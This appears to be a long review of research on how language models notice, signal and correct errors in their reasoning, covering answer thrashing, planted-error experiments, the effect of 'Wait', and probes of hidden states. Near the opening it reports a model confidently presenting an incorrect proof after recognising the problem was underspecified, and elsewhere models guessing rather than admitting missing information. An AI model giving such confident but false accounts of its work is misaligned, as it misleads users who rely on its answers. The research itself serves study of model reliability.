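Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger frontier model, describes two examples. In the first, the model was asked to prove an inequality that can't be proved. It quickly recognised that the problem was underspecified but attempted a proof anyway, writing several times that it was stuck. It then set the free variables to zero, which makes the problem trivial, worked through 56 versions of this approach and confidently presented an incorrect proof. In the second, a command-line tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get round the fault before drafting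 an apology for being unable to answer. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate what was happening in the model's hidden states, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

### Answer thrashing

Sometimes a model does try repeatedly to change course but keeps making the same mistake, which Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model has to find the area S of a triangle and reaches the equation −½S = −12. It correctly works out more than once that S = 24, but it keeps writing that the answer is 48. It notices almost immediately, commenting "I keep writing 48 by accident", says that the answer is 24, and writes 48 again. Eventually it suggests that a demon has possessed it. In its final response it derives S = 24 and, in the next line, gives the area as 48.

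On the five-moment timeline, the model here states its doubt very soon after the error and immediately attempts a repair, but the repair fails. The same happened to the people with aphasia who rejected a word and couldn't replace it.

Anthropic traced this case to a mistake in the training data. The answer key listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for giving the wrong answer. Two methods of examining the model's internals supported this explanation. One traced the written "48" back to a component that promoted the output "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The other translated the hidden state at a token of the problem into words, which included "the standard answer is 48". The model had apparently memorised 48 even though it calculated a different answer.

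A wrong answer key can't explain every case, because the later card, for Claude Mythos Preview, reports thrashing on other material, including variable names in code. The web page *Answer Thrashing* describes the card's two examples. In one, the model keeps writing "81.0 mW" when it means a different number. In the other, it tries to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. Momentum may also make each repetition more likely.

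Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. This is around 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6's, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Mythos Preview usually recovers and gives the correct output, but it occasionally gives up and returns something empty, such as a blank list. Anthropic saw no distressed reasoning of this kind when people used Claude Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests.

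Anthropic associates some patterns in Claude Mythos Preview's hidden state with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged." Across 40 examples, these patterns became much stronger when the model first gave the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. The timing suggests that the model's internal state changed when it made the mistake, along with its comments about the mistake, though the labels don't show that it feels anything.

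### Why the model carries on

Thrashing is the clearest evidence that a model can reach a correct judgement but fail to turn it into output. It also fits one explanation of overthinking reported in Hu and colleagues' survey, that a model's first, intuitive answer conflicts with its later reasoning.

The same explanation works less well for missing premises. Gu and colleagues added an instruction to check first whether all the necessary information was there, and to say explicitly if it wasn't. The models then abstained in 90% to 93% of the cases where they detected a missing premise, up from about 40%. An extra instruction should not have helped so much if the models had been unable to act on their judgement.

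The early doubts depend on the question, although a habit of phrasing may account for some of the near-perfect suspicion rates. When a premise was missing from a GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with 4 times for the complete version. Part of the increase came from longer responses, but the rate per paragraph still rose about fourfold. A model writing from habit would also be unlikely to identify the missing discount in the question about Kyle's book.

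It can also be reasonable to keep going after a doubt. In a competition problem, a fact that seems to be missing may follow from the others, and a solver who gave up at the first doubt would abandon many solvable problems. But DeepSeek-R1's extra text doesn't look much like checking. It used the word "check" 3.8 times per response when a premise was missing and 2.5 times when it wasn't, but the number of paragraphs grew faster, so the word became rarer per paragraph. And a model that confirms by careful checking that information is missing should abstain, whereas DeepSeek-R1 usually ended with a guess.

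The best-supported explanation is that models learn in training to always give an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. A guess with even a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so training favours guessing even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

Gu and colleagues tried a different reward, which gave 1 for abstaining when information was missing and −1 for abstaining when it wasn't. Let q be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and c the chance of getting it right if it is answerable. The average rewards are then:

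abstain: q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

answer: (1 − q) · c

If c is 0.9, abstaining earns more once q exceeds about 0.66. A model trained this way should still answer when it only mildly suspects a problem, but abstain when it is fairly sure there is one. After training with this reward, the share of detections that led to abstention rose to 81% for the DeepSeek model and 92% for the Qwen model.

Comparisons between models trained in different ways support the same conclusion. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. These pairs may differ in more than reasoning training, but two fine-tuning experiments avoid that problem by starting from a single model.

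Huang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same set of complete and incomplete problems. The copy trained only on final answers produced requests for information on 78% of the MATH500 problems with a missing premise. The copy trained on both the answers and the reasoning behind them did so on 57%, although it solved more of the complete problems (81% compared with 73%).

In the other, Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the unanswerable formulas. Qwen's responses to GSM8K questions became longer, especially when a premise was missing, and it abstained less often. This shows that one model can easily pass the behaviour to another, but not how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it. Fan and colleagues suspect the cause was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers without limiting length enough, though they didn't test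 this. Reasoning training doesn't always have this effect, since o1 abstained on more of the incomplete GSM8K questions than GPT-4o did.

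## Experiments that plant an error in the trace

Researchers who plant an error know exactly where the trace goes wrong. When the model continues from that point, it may correct the mistake openly, reach the right answer without mentioning the mistake, or build on the mistake and get the answer wrong.

### What happens after a planted error

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved in at least three written steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the pencil example, they would have changed "17 × 24 = 408" to "17 × 24 = 398" and cut the trace there. Other alterations were in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct.

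The model had already solved the same problem, so a wrong answer probably comes from the altered step rather than a lack of ability. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model from Google that the researchers prompted to reason step by step.

| Problems | Accuracy without an error | Right answer, error not mentioned | Open correction | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
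| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Errors spread more on problems that were harder for the model. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and only 0.8% to error type, but error type seems to matter more than that. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Changing a statement in words did so in only 19% to 24% of cases on that task and two similar ones.

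The split between open and silent recovery is much less certain. Claude Haiku, a language model, sorted the continuations, and the share of recoveries it labelled silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other 97% of the time but found fewer open corrections than Haiku did. The counts of wrong answers don't have this problem.

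### The same error in two places

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but not do so. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by presenting each error twice, once in a user message that the model replies to and once, in the same words, at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message evidently knows enough to correct it.

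The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers (such as 3 for "1 + 1"), 1,313 GSM8K problems with reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 added, and 448 competition problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui calls the gap between the two versions the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

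For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K problems, this is 1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971. A value of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own text, and 0 means it recovers equally often wherever the error is.

| Model, on GSM8K problems | Accuracy, error in user's text | Accuracy, error in model's text | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | 65.2% | 1.9% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 65.5% | 32.8% |
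| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 69.2% | 59.9% | 13.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 ordinary models, and it also appears outside maths. When Llama-3.3-70B had to track objects that people swapped, it reached the right answer 93.1% of the time with the error in the user's text and 12.7% of the time with the error in its own text.

An error in the user's message gives the model a new turn in which to respond, whereas after "The answer is 3" in its own output, the model can end its response, which is what usually follows an answer. This difference is a simpler explanation than the models defending their own mistakes. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of starting a new turn.

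### The effect of "Wait"

Adding the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's text removed most of the gap. The table gives average accuracy for the ordinary models:

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in model's text | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
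| Error in user's text | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models could correct most of the planted errors but didn't do so without the added word. They may have noticed the errors only after "Wait" appeared, since it prevents the model from ending its response and makes rechecking a natural way to continue. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct step.

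Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. After an error in its own text, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% accuracy with its reasoning mode off, 79.3% with the mode off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with the mode on. Turning on the reasoning mode therefore had a similar but somewhat larger effect on accuracy than adding "Wait".

Some reasoning models wrote "Wait" on their own. On the GSM8K problems, QwQ-32B began its continuation with the word 73% of the time, showing doubt immediately after the planted text. However, a model that double-checks everything would also begin this way, so the word alone doesn't show that QwQ-32B had noticed the error.

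Training data probably explains much of the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in sets of training examples. The median example contained none of these words in five sets for ordinary models, but 170 in OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning traces.

### Right answers after a wrong trace

The distilled DeepSeek models that Phan and colleagues tested often reached the right answer even though they never corrected the planted error in the trace. GPT-5 wrote the opening of each trace in the style of a reasoning model and stopped just after the first wrong calculation. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was "3 + 4 = 6". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded in its trace that she makes $20. After the end-of-trace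 marker, it rewrote the solution with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

The researchers considered two explanations that don't involve detecting the error. The model might have memorised the answer from GSM8K, or it might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again. They varied the set-up to test both. The table gives the share of problems in which the answer was right and the trace was still wrong:

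| Condition | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 55% | 74% |
| New problems with different names and numbers | 69% | 72% |
| Question removed | 41% | 67% |
| Answer has to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 32% | 63% |
| Trace closed straight after the slip | 67% | 80% |
| "Wait" added after the slip | 22% | 30% |

The new problems rule out the possibility that the model remembered the answer, because changing the numbers changes the answer. The evidence that the model did not ignore the trace is weaker. When the question was missing, the trace still said that the owner eats three eggs and bakes with four, so the model may have recalculated 3 + 4 correctly without detecting that the earlier result was wrong.

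Several other results fit this explanation. Recovery was most common when the trace ended right after the slip, so the model had no further reasoning in which to find it. Recovery was less common when the answer had to build on the trace, especially for the smaller model. Phan and colleagues also found that hidden states differ between cases where the model recovers and cases where it doesn't, but they would differ whether the model detected the slip or just recalculated.

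Adding "Wait" made silent recovery rarer on these problems because the models more often fixed the error in the trace. In the egg problem, though, the 32B model wrote that something didn't seem right, then repeated that the owner uses 6 eggs and arrived at $20 again. It closed the trace there and still answered $18.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Models recover far less often from their own errors than from planted ones. When Phan and colleagues left GSM8K traces unaltered, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of them, and it still gave the right answer after only about 11% of those wrong traces (1.9% of all traces). For the 14B and 32B models, the rates were about 7% and 9%. With planted errors, all three models recovered silently in more than half of cases.

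Tsui found a similar difference. Two collections of real errors include mistakes that small Llama and Qwen models had made and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these mistakes in a user's message, they reached the right answer only 4% to 11% of the time. Some of the problems are very hard, but leaving out the two hardest sources raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate only to 12.4%. Its rate for planted errors in GSM8K problems was 65.2%.

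Part of the difference comes from selection, since these collections contain only errors that the model had already failed to correct. A more basic reason is that a model would almost never write a planted slip like "3 + 4 = 6" itself, so it can fix the slip by redoing the sum. But an error that comes from misunderstanding the question or not knowing a method is likely to recur on a second attempt. Recovery rates for planted slips therefore probably overestimate how often models recover from their own mistakes.

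Some planted errors are also obviously artificial. Jia and Mu concede that no model would spontaneously write "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus". They argue that the design still resembles cases where a model has to work with wrong text from elsewhere, such as a search result or another AI system's notes. For studying those cases, it helps that the model didn't write the error.

### Longer detours

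Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted whole passages of reasoning instead of single slips. They used four kinds:

| Passage | Content |
|---|---|
| Uninformative | Rambling that contains nothing about the problem |
| Irrelevant | Reasoning about a completely different question |
| Misdirecting | Reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question |
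| Incorrect | An attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer |

The researchers first asked five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to judge whether each passage was helpful. The models were good at recognising every kind of passage except incorrect reasoning, and the larger ones recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly. The researchers then placed the same passages at the start of the models' traces and let the models continue from there. Accuracy fell for all four kinds, by as much as 92% of its original value.

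A model can therefore identify a passage as irrelevant when asked to judge it, yet continue it when it appears in the model's own trace. Judging is the easier task, because the instructions specified what sort of fault to look for, while a model solving a problem had to check for faults without being prompted.

In three families of reasoning models, larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant passage was short. The smallest DeepSeek model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest when the trace contained only the first tenth of an irrelevant passage. Larger models were still better at identifying such passages.

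Yang and colleagues read 60 of the 70B model's responses to these short passages. In 16 of the 30 successes, the model noticed in its trace that it was working on the wrong question. In nine others it returned to the right question only in its final answer, and in five it got the answer by luck. In 28 of the 30 failures, it kept working on the irrelevant question.

Yet in 29 of the 30 failures, the model stopped at least once to check a detail of the irrelevant problem, without checking whether it was solving the right problem. Counting "Wait" in these traces would therefore pick up many expressions of doubt, but none about the planted error.

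Prompting the models to reconsider helped only in part. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect reasoning and full-length misdirecting passages, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. "Wait" is much less effective after a long wrong argument than after a single slip.

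### Early and late errors

An early error can affect more of the later steps, but it also leaves the model more steps in which to notice the mistake. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested where errors do the most harm. They altered GSM8K solutions and had Qwen2.5-7B, which is not a reasoning model, continue from them. In four-step solutions, changing a number reduced accuracy by 14.6 percentage points at step 2, 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. The researchers suggest that models become more committed to their line of reasoning as they go on.

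That isn't clear evidence of momentum, because the last step of a solution usually contains the answer. A model given an error there has nothing left to work out and may just repeat the number. The test therefore can't distinguish commitment from a lack of further steps in which the model could notice the error.

The paper's results are also inconsistent. An appendix gives drops of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points when numbers are changed at steps 2, 3 and 4, which would mean that position hardly matters. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it's unclear whether late errors are harder to correct.

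### When the problem changes halfway

In another kind of experiment, the model's reasoning is sound until the problem changes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) altered maths and programming problems, let reasoning models start work on them and then inserted a correction into the trace. In one programming problem, judges initially give each band a score between 0 and y, and the correction changes the lowest score to 1. The instructions had warned the models to expect such updates. The experimenters know exactly when the earlier reasoning became wrong, and the model doesn't have to find the fault itself.

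The main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, with corrections inserted 10% to 90% of the way through a trace. Accuracy fell by up to 60%, and generally fell more when the correction came later. Models often questioned the correction and went back to the original version. In the example about the bands, the model quoted both ranges, wrote "Wait, no" and kept comparing them. When the correction was inserted 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors that followed involved this kind of doubt, though GPT-OSS-20B rarely showed it.

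In these traces, the model expressed doubt about the evidence against what it had already written, which kept it on its old line of reasoning. Such caution is sometimes reasonable, because text presented as the user's can be false, but here it led to wrong answers.

Adding a short note after the correction eliminated the drop in accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, even for late corrections. The note was written in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. The models were therefore already able to redo the work on those two benchmarks. Problems remained on harder tasks, with AIME accuracy still falling and Qwen3-8B still struggling with programming.

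Memorised answers don't explain these results. Each correction restored a problem from a public benchmark, so a model might have remembered the original answer. But when Wu and colleagues gave models the altered problems without a correction, the models almost never gave the original answers.

### Inserting doubt after a real error

Experimenters can also let the model make its own errors and insert only expressions of doubt. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four ordinary models solve maths problems and state after each step, as percentages, how confident they were in that step and in the solution so far. The study used only problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first wrong step in each failed solution.

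The stated confidence gave almost no warning of errors. It averaged between 95% and 99.9% at the first wrong step, depending on the model. It fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B and fewer than 2% in the other models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence separated sound steps from unsound ones with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to chance.

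Theron then cut solutions just after the first wrong step and replaced the stated confidence with 95% or 10%. In some runs, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the model's confidence in the solution was below 50%. Another version kept the original confidence and added a sentence beginning "Wait", saying that the step contained an error. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer. The first column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the success rate of complete attempts at such problems.

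| Model | From the beginning | 95% inserted | 10% inserted | 10% and instruction to re-examine | Told which step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 | 60% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

Low confidence helped every model, even though the number doesn't identify the error. It also made them reconsider far more often. Llama used words associated with backtracking in 17.3% of continuations with an inserted confidence of 95% and no instruction, and in 92.3% with 10% and the instruction. But only 32.5% of those continuations were correct, so in at least 60% of all cases Llama reconsidered and still got the answer wrong. No model solved 40% of the problems with an inserted confidence of 10%. Only Phi-4 exceeded 40% in any condition,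 when the prompt identified the incorrect step.

Inserted doubt also lowered accuracy when the step was correct. After a correct step, the 10% statement and the instruction made Llama reconsider 91.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as after an error. Its accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 76.2% when the inserted number was 95%. Llama was reacting to the number, apparently regardless of whether the step was correct.

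Whether inserting doubt pays therefore depends on how often the flagged steps are really wrong. Theron calculates the break-even share from the accuracy gained after wrong steps and lost after correct ones:

break-even share = loss / (gain + loss)

For Llama, the gain is 32.5 − 16.6 = 15.9 points, since it solved 16.6% with 95% inserted under the same instruction. The loss is 76.2 − 53.4 = 22.8 points. The doubt therefore helps overall only if at least 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 59% of the flagged steps are wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, which abandoned fewer correct solutions, the threshold is 28%.

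### Whether noticing is the only obstacle

Theron concludes that error detection, rather than the ability to repair errors, limits self-correction. Tyen and colleagues, whom the study cites, had earlier found that language models couldn't locate reasoning errors but could correct them once they knew the location. The effect of "Wait" in Tsui's benchmark also supports this conclusion, since most models needed only a prompt to look again.

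Theron's own results don't fit such a strong conclusion. Detection clearly failed, but pointing out the wrong step still left between 57% and 87% of the problems unsolved, even though the models could often solve them. Llama succeeded in 55% of its complete attempts, but in only 35% of continuations after its first error was pointed out. The comparison isn't exact, because failed solutions come more often from the harder problems, and because Opus 5.5 sometimes picks the wrong step (it found the exact step in 85 of 100 labelled solutions). Neither problem seems large enough to explain Mistral's drop from 42% to 13%, and repair would probably still look hard without them.

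When a slip is planted in an easy problem, noticing it may be almost the only difficulty, because the model can fix it by redoing the calculation. After its own error, a model also has to find an alternative, and after a long wrong passage it has to stop following text that is still in its input. The experiments with changed problems show that a model can even reject correct information in front of it. Reasoning models may be better at the steps after noticing than the four ordinary models that Theron tested.

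It is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the wrong text itself. An experimenter could test this by comparing how the model continues when it is told that its last step is wrong with how it continues when that step is removed. If the model did much better without the step, the difficulty would come more from the wrong text than from a lack of skill. Feng and colleagues found that deleting failed branches from DeepSeek-R1's traces more than doubled recovery from the last failed branch, which suggests that the model would do much better without the step.

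## Signals of error inside the model before it says anything

When a model builds on a planted error without comment, the trace can't show whether the model missed the error or registered it and carried on, so researchers look for an error signal in the model's hidden state. They have found candidate signals in many models, some of which appear as soon as the model reads the wrong number. Establishing what these signals represent is harder, and connecting them to a later change of course is harder still.

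### A signal at the wrong number

One experimenter spent a weekend looking for an error signal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model reasoned about competition maths problems. The experimenter cut each trace at a natural break about halfway through, then made a copy with the last number changed. This gave about 49,000 pairs of clean and corrupted traces.

Many of the changes had little effect on what the model would write next, so the experimenter kept only the pairs in which the change raised the scores of words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" by more than 3 on average. About 21,000 pairs remained. A rise of 3 multiplies a word's odds by about 20 (e³ ≈ 20) if the other words' scores stay the same.

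A model computes each hidden state in stages called layers, and this model has 28. The experimenter took the average hidden state at layer 20 for each version and subtracted one from the other:

v = mean(h, corrupted) − mean(h, clean)

The signal at each token is how far its hidden state lies along the direction v. In one plotted pair, the signal differed strongly between the two versions at the changed number itself, the earliest point where it could differ.

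The difference shrank as the text went on. The experimenter suggested that the model may either catch an error quickly or miss it. But the text after the changed number came from the clean trace and read as though nothing had gone wrong, which may have weakened the signal.

The uncorrected mistake with the strongest signal, mentioned earlier, came from a trace with no changed numbers, so it was the model's own. A strong signal without a correction suggests that detection and correction are separate steps. The experimenter did not count how often the signal missed an error or appeared without one, so its reliability is unknown.

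If detection is immediate, something else must delay the correction. The experimenter guessed that later layers hold it back until the end of a sentence or line. The only support for this is that the model interrupted itself ungrammatically when the experimenter turned the signal up. If the guess is right, a model that had written "17 × 24 = 398" would finish its sentence before writing "Wait", which would explain part of the delay. The 21,000 pairs can't test this because they all end at a break. A better test would place the same error at different distances from the end of a sentence and check whether the delay grows with the distance.

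### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

Goel and colleagues controlled the errors more closely. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and calculated every intermediate result exactly. In the corrupted versions, one earlier step had a wrong result, which could be off by one, ten times too large, in the wrong unit, or produced by adding instead of multiplying. Their probes detected these errors almost perfectly, as described earlier, but couldn't predict which ones would make the final answer wrong.

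These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons, as six invented traces show:

| Trace | Final answer | Probe's error score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | 0.02 |
| Clean | Right | 0.05 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.97 |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 0.99 |
| Corrupted | Right | 0.96 |
| Corrupted | Right | 1.00 |

We measure detection by comparing corrupted traces with clean ones. The corrupted trace scores higher in all eight pairs, so the AUROC is 1. We measure failure prediction by comparing corrupted traces that ended in a wrong answer with those that ended in a right one. The trace with the wrong answer scores higher in two of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe gives every corrupted trace a high score, whatever the model does next. Recovery may depend on something else, such as whether the model redoes the sum.

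The chance-level result is weaker evidence than it looks. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect errors but tested it on failures, and a probe trained on failures might have done better. By their formula, the comparison group also includes problems that a model would have got wrong even without the planted error, and the four models without a reasoning mode solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems.

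The results for the reasoning mode are even harder to interpret. With the mode off, Qwen3-4B solved 29.1% of the clean problems and 27.9% of the corrupted ones. When Goel and colleagues turned it on, the model solved only 12.8% and 1.2%. Its outputs averaged only about 90 tokens, so a length limit may have cut off much of the reasoning. The probe worked as well as before, but the experiment is a poor test of what a reasoning model does with the signal.

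### An unusual number or a wrong one

A probe can also succeed without detecting a judgement of error. The corrupted context contains a number that the clean one doesn't, and the probe may only be detecting that the number is unusual. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units and size can reveal which context is corrupted.

Goel and colleagues' own data suggest that this accounts for a lot. At layer 0, the model has not yet combined any token's representation with another's. A probe on the average of these representations already had an AUROC of about 0.91. They point out that the average includes tokens from after the model had processed the error, but at this layer the probe can only detect which tokens are present.

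With the last token alone, the AUROC was 0.5 at layer 0 and jumped by about 0.4 after one layer. One layer is enough to pick up which numbers appear in the context, but it seems very little for checking a calculation. Checking is more likely to explain the smaller rise in later layers, from about 0.9 to above 0.98.

In their best reply to this objection, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every held-out type, including results that were off by one, so the probe had not just learned features specific to each type. But the problems came from 12 templates with fixed sets of starting numbers, so wrong results of every type may have looked unusual next to the correct ones.

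A stricter test would use the same numbers in right and wrong equations:

| | "= 391" | "= 408" |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 23" | Right | Wrong |
| "17 × 24" | Wrong | Right |

Each number appears equally often in right and wrong equations, so a probe that detected only which numbers were present would do no better than chance.

Models may rely on surface checks. *The Validation Gap* (2025) found that small models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B tend to check arithmetic by whether the numbers in the text are consistent, without redoing the calculation. The models can compute the right result, but it is not fully available in the middle layers, where the check takes place.

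In a reasoning model of the usual design, a middle layer can use only what the layers below it computed about earlier tokens. If a result first emerges in a late layer, a check in a middle layer can't use it unless the model writes it down. Redoing "17 × 24" in the trace would therefore be useful even if the model had already worked out 408 internally.

### Signs of an error before the model writes it

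Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, avoided the problem of the unusual number by looking at the hidden state before the model had written an answer. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small ordinary language model, add three-digit numbers, and they trained probes at the equals sign. One type of probe turns the hidden state into a point on a plane and converts its angle θ into a digit:

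digit = 10 · θ / 360°

An angle of 144°, for example, stands for 4. One probe was trained to predict the first digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, each was right more than 90% of the time. The model got half of these sums wrong, so the second probe must have found the correct digit for at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

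The second probe could have added the two numbers itself, but this seems unlikely because other probes could read those numbers as early as layer 5, while the correct sum became readable only much later. Sun and colleagues think the hidden state most likely contains partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probe cleans up.

When the two probes disagree, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Detectors that use this disagreement, or that were trained directly on whether the model was correct, were mostly more than 90% accurate on the sums and 80% to 90% accurate on the steps of simple word problems. This signal may be a counterpart to the inner route in speech, by which people notice a wrong word before saying it. It also resembles the conflict account, in which two candidates compete at the moment of choice. However, a probe needs labelled examples to learn which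 digit is correct, and these results give no evidence that Gemma can identify it.

### Whether an answer will be right

For longer reasoning, researchers usually train probes to predict whether an answer is right rather than to detect a particular error. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* trained such probes for QwQ-32B and five distilled DeepSeek-R1 models. It split each trace wherever the model wrote something like "wait" or "alternatively", so that each chunk contained one intermediate answer. The probes predicted whether these answers were correct with an AUROC mostly above 0.7, and above 0.9 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, though that test covered only 25 problems.

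The probes also worked before the answer appeared. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on competition maths, they were right 65% of the time a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the chunks contained a correct answer, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUROC is better evidence because this imbalance doesn't inflate it, and it also rose through the chunk, to about 0.84.

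The models made little use of this information. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct would have saved about 24% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues asked whether such information is hidden from someone reading the trace. On the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, their probe had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier that used only the words had 0.59. They interpret the gap as evidence that the model conceals information it holds internally. But their text classifier only used word frequencies, and a better one might have narrowed the gap.

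A probe may also predict failure by detecting that a question is hard. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets it right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and gets it right once. A probe that detects only the difficulty of the question gives every answer to the easy one a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it scores the right one higher in 81, the same in 18 and lower in one. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

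Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this explanation on Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only outputs that had not yet given an answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct:

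| Test | Baseline | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| First set of puzzles; baseline uses the probabilities of the written tokens | 0.515 | 0.758 |
| Second, harder set; baseline also uses facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the depth of the proof | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Two answers to the same puzzle in the second set | 0.52 | 0.74 |

On the second set, the baseline did as well as the hidden states. Combining them gave 0.734, but the improvement over the baseline was too uncertain to rule out zero. The hidden states were clearly better when comparing answers to the same puzzle, which removes the effect of difficulty.

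Even that signal may not indicate error. In 78% of such pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. Kirin suggests that the model was moving too quickly towards a wrong answer, and the probe may have detected that speed. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens from the text alone did almost as well as the probe on pairs from the same puzzle (0.719 against 0.740), so the text itself contained much of the information. The result was also uncertain on GSM8K (53%) and in a closely related model (57%).

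Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that in four ordinary models, wrong traces had higher error scores on average than right traces for the same problem, although the difference was slight in Qwen2.5-14B. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model they tested, right traces scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, so this test could easily have missed a real signal. The evidence is therefore weakest for reasoning models, which backtrack the most.

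### Which errors a model can correct

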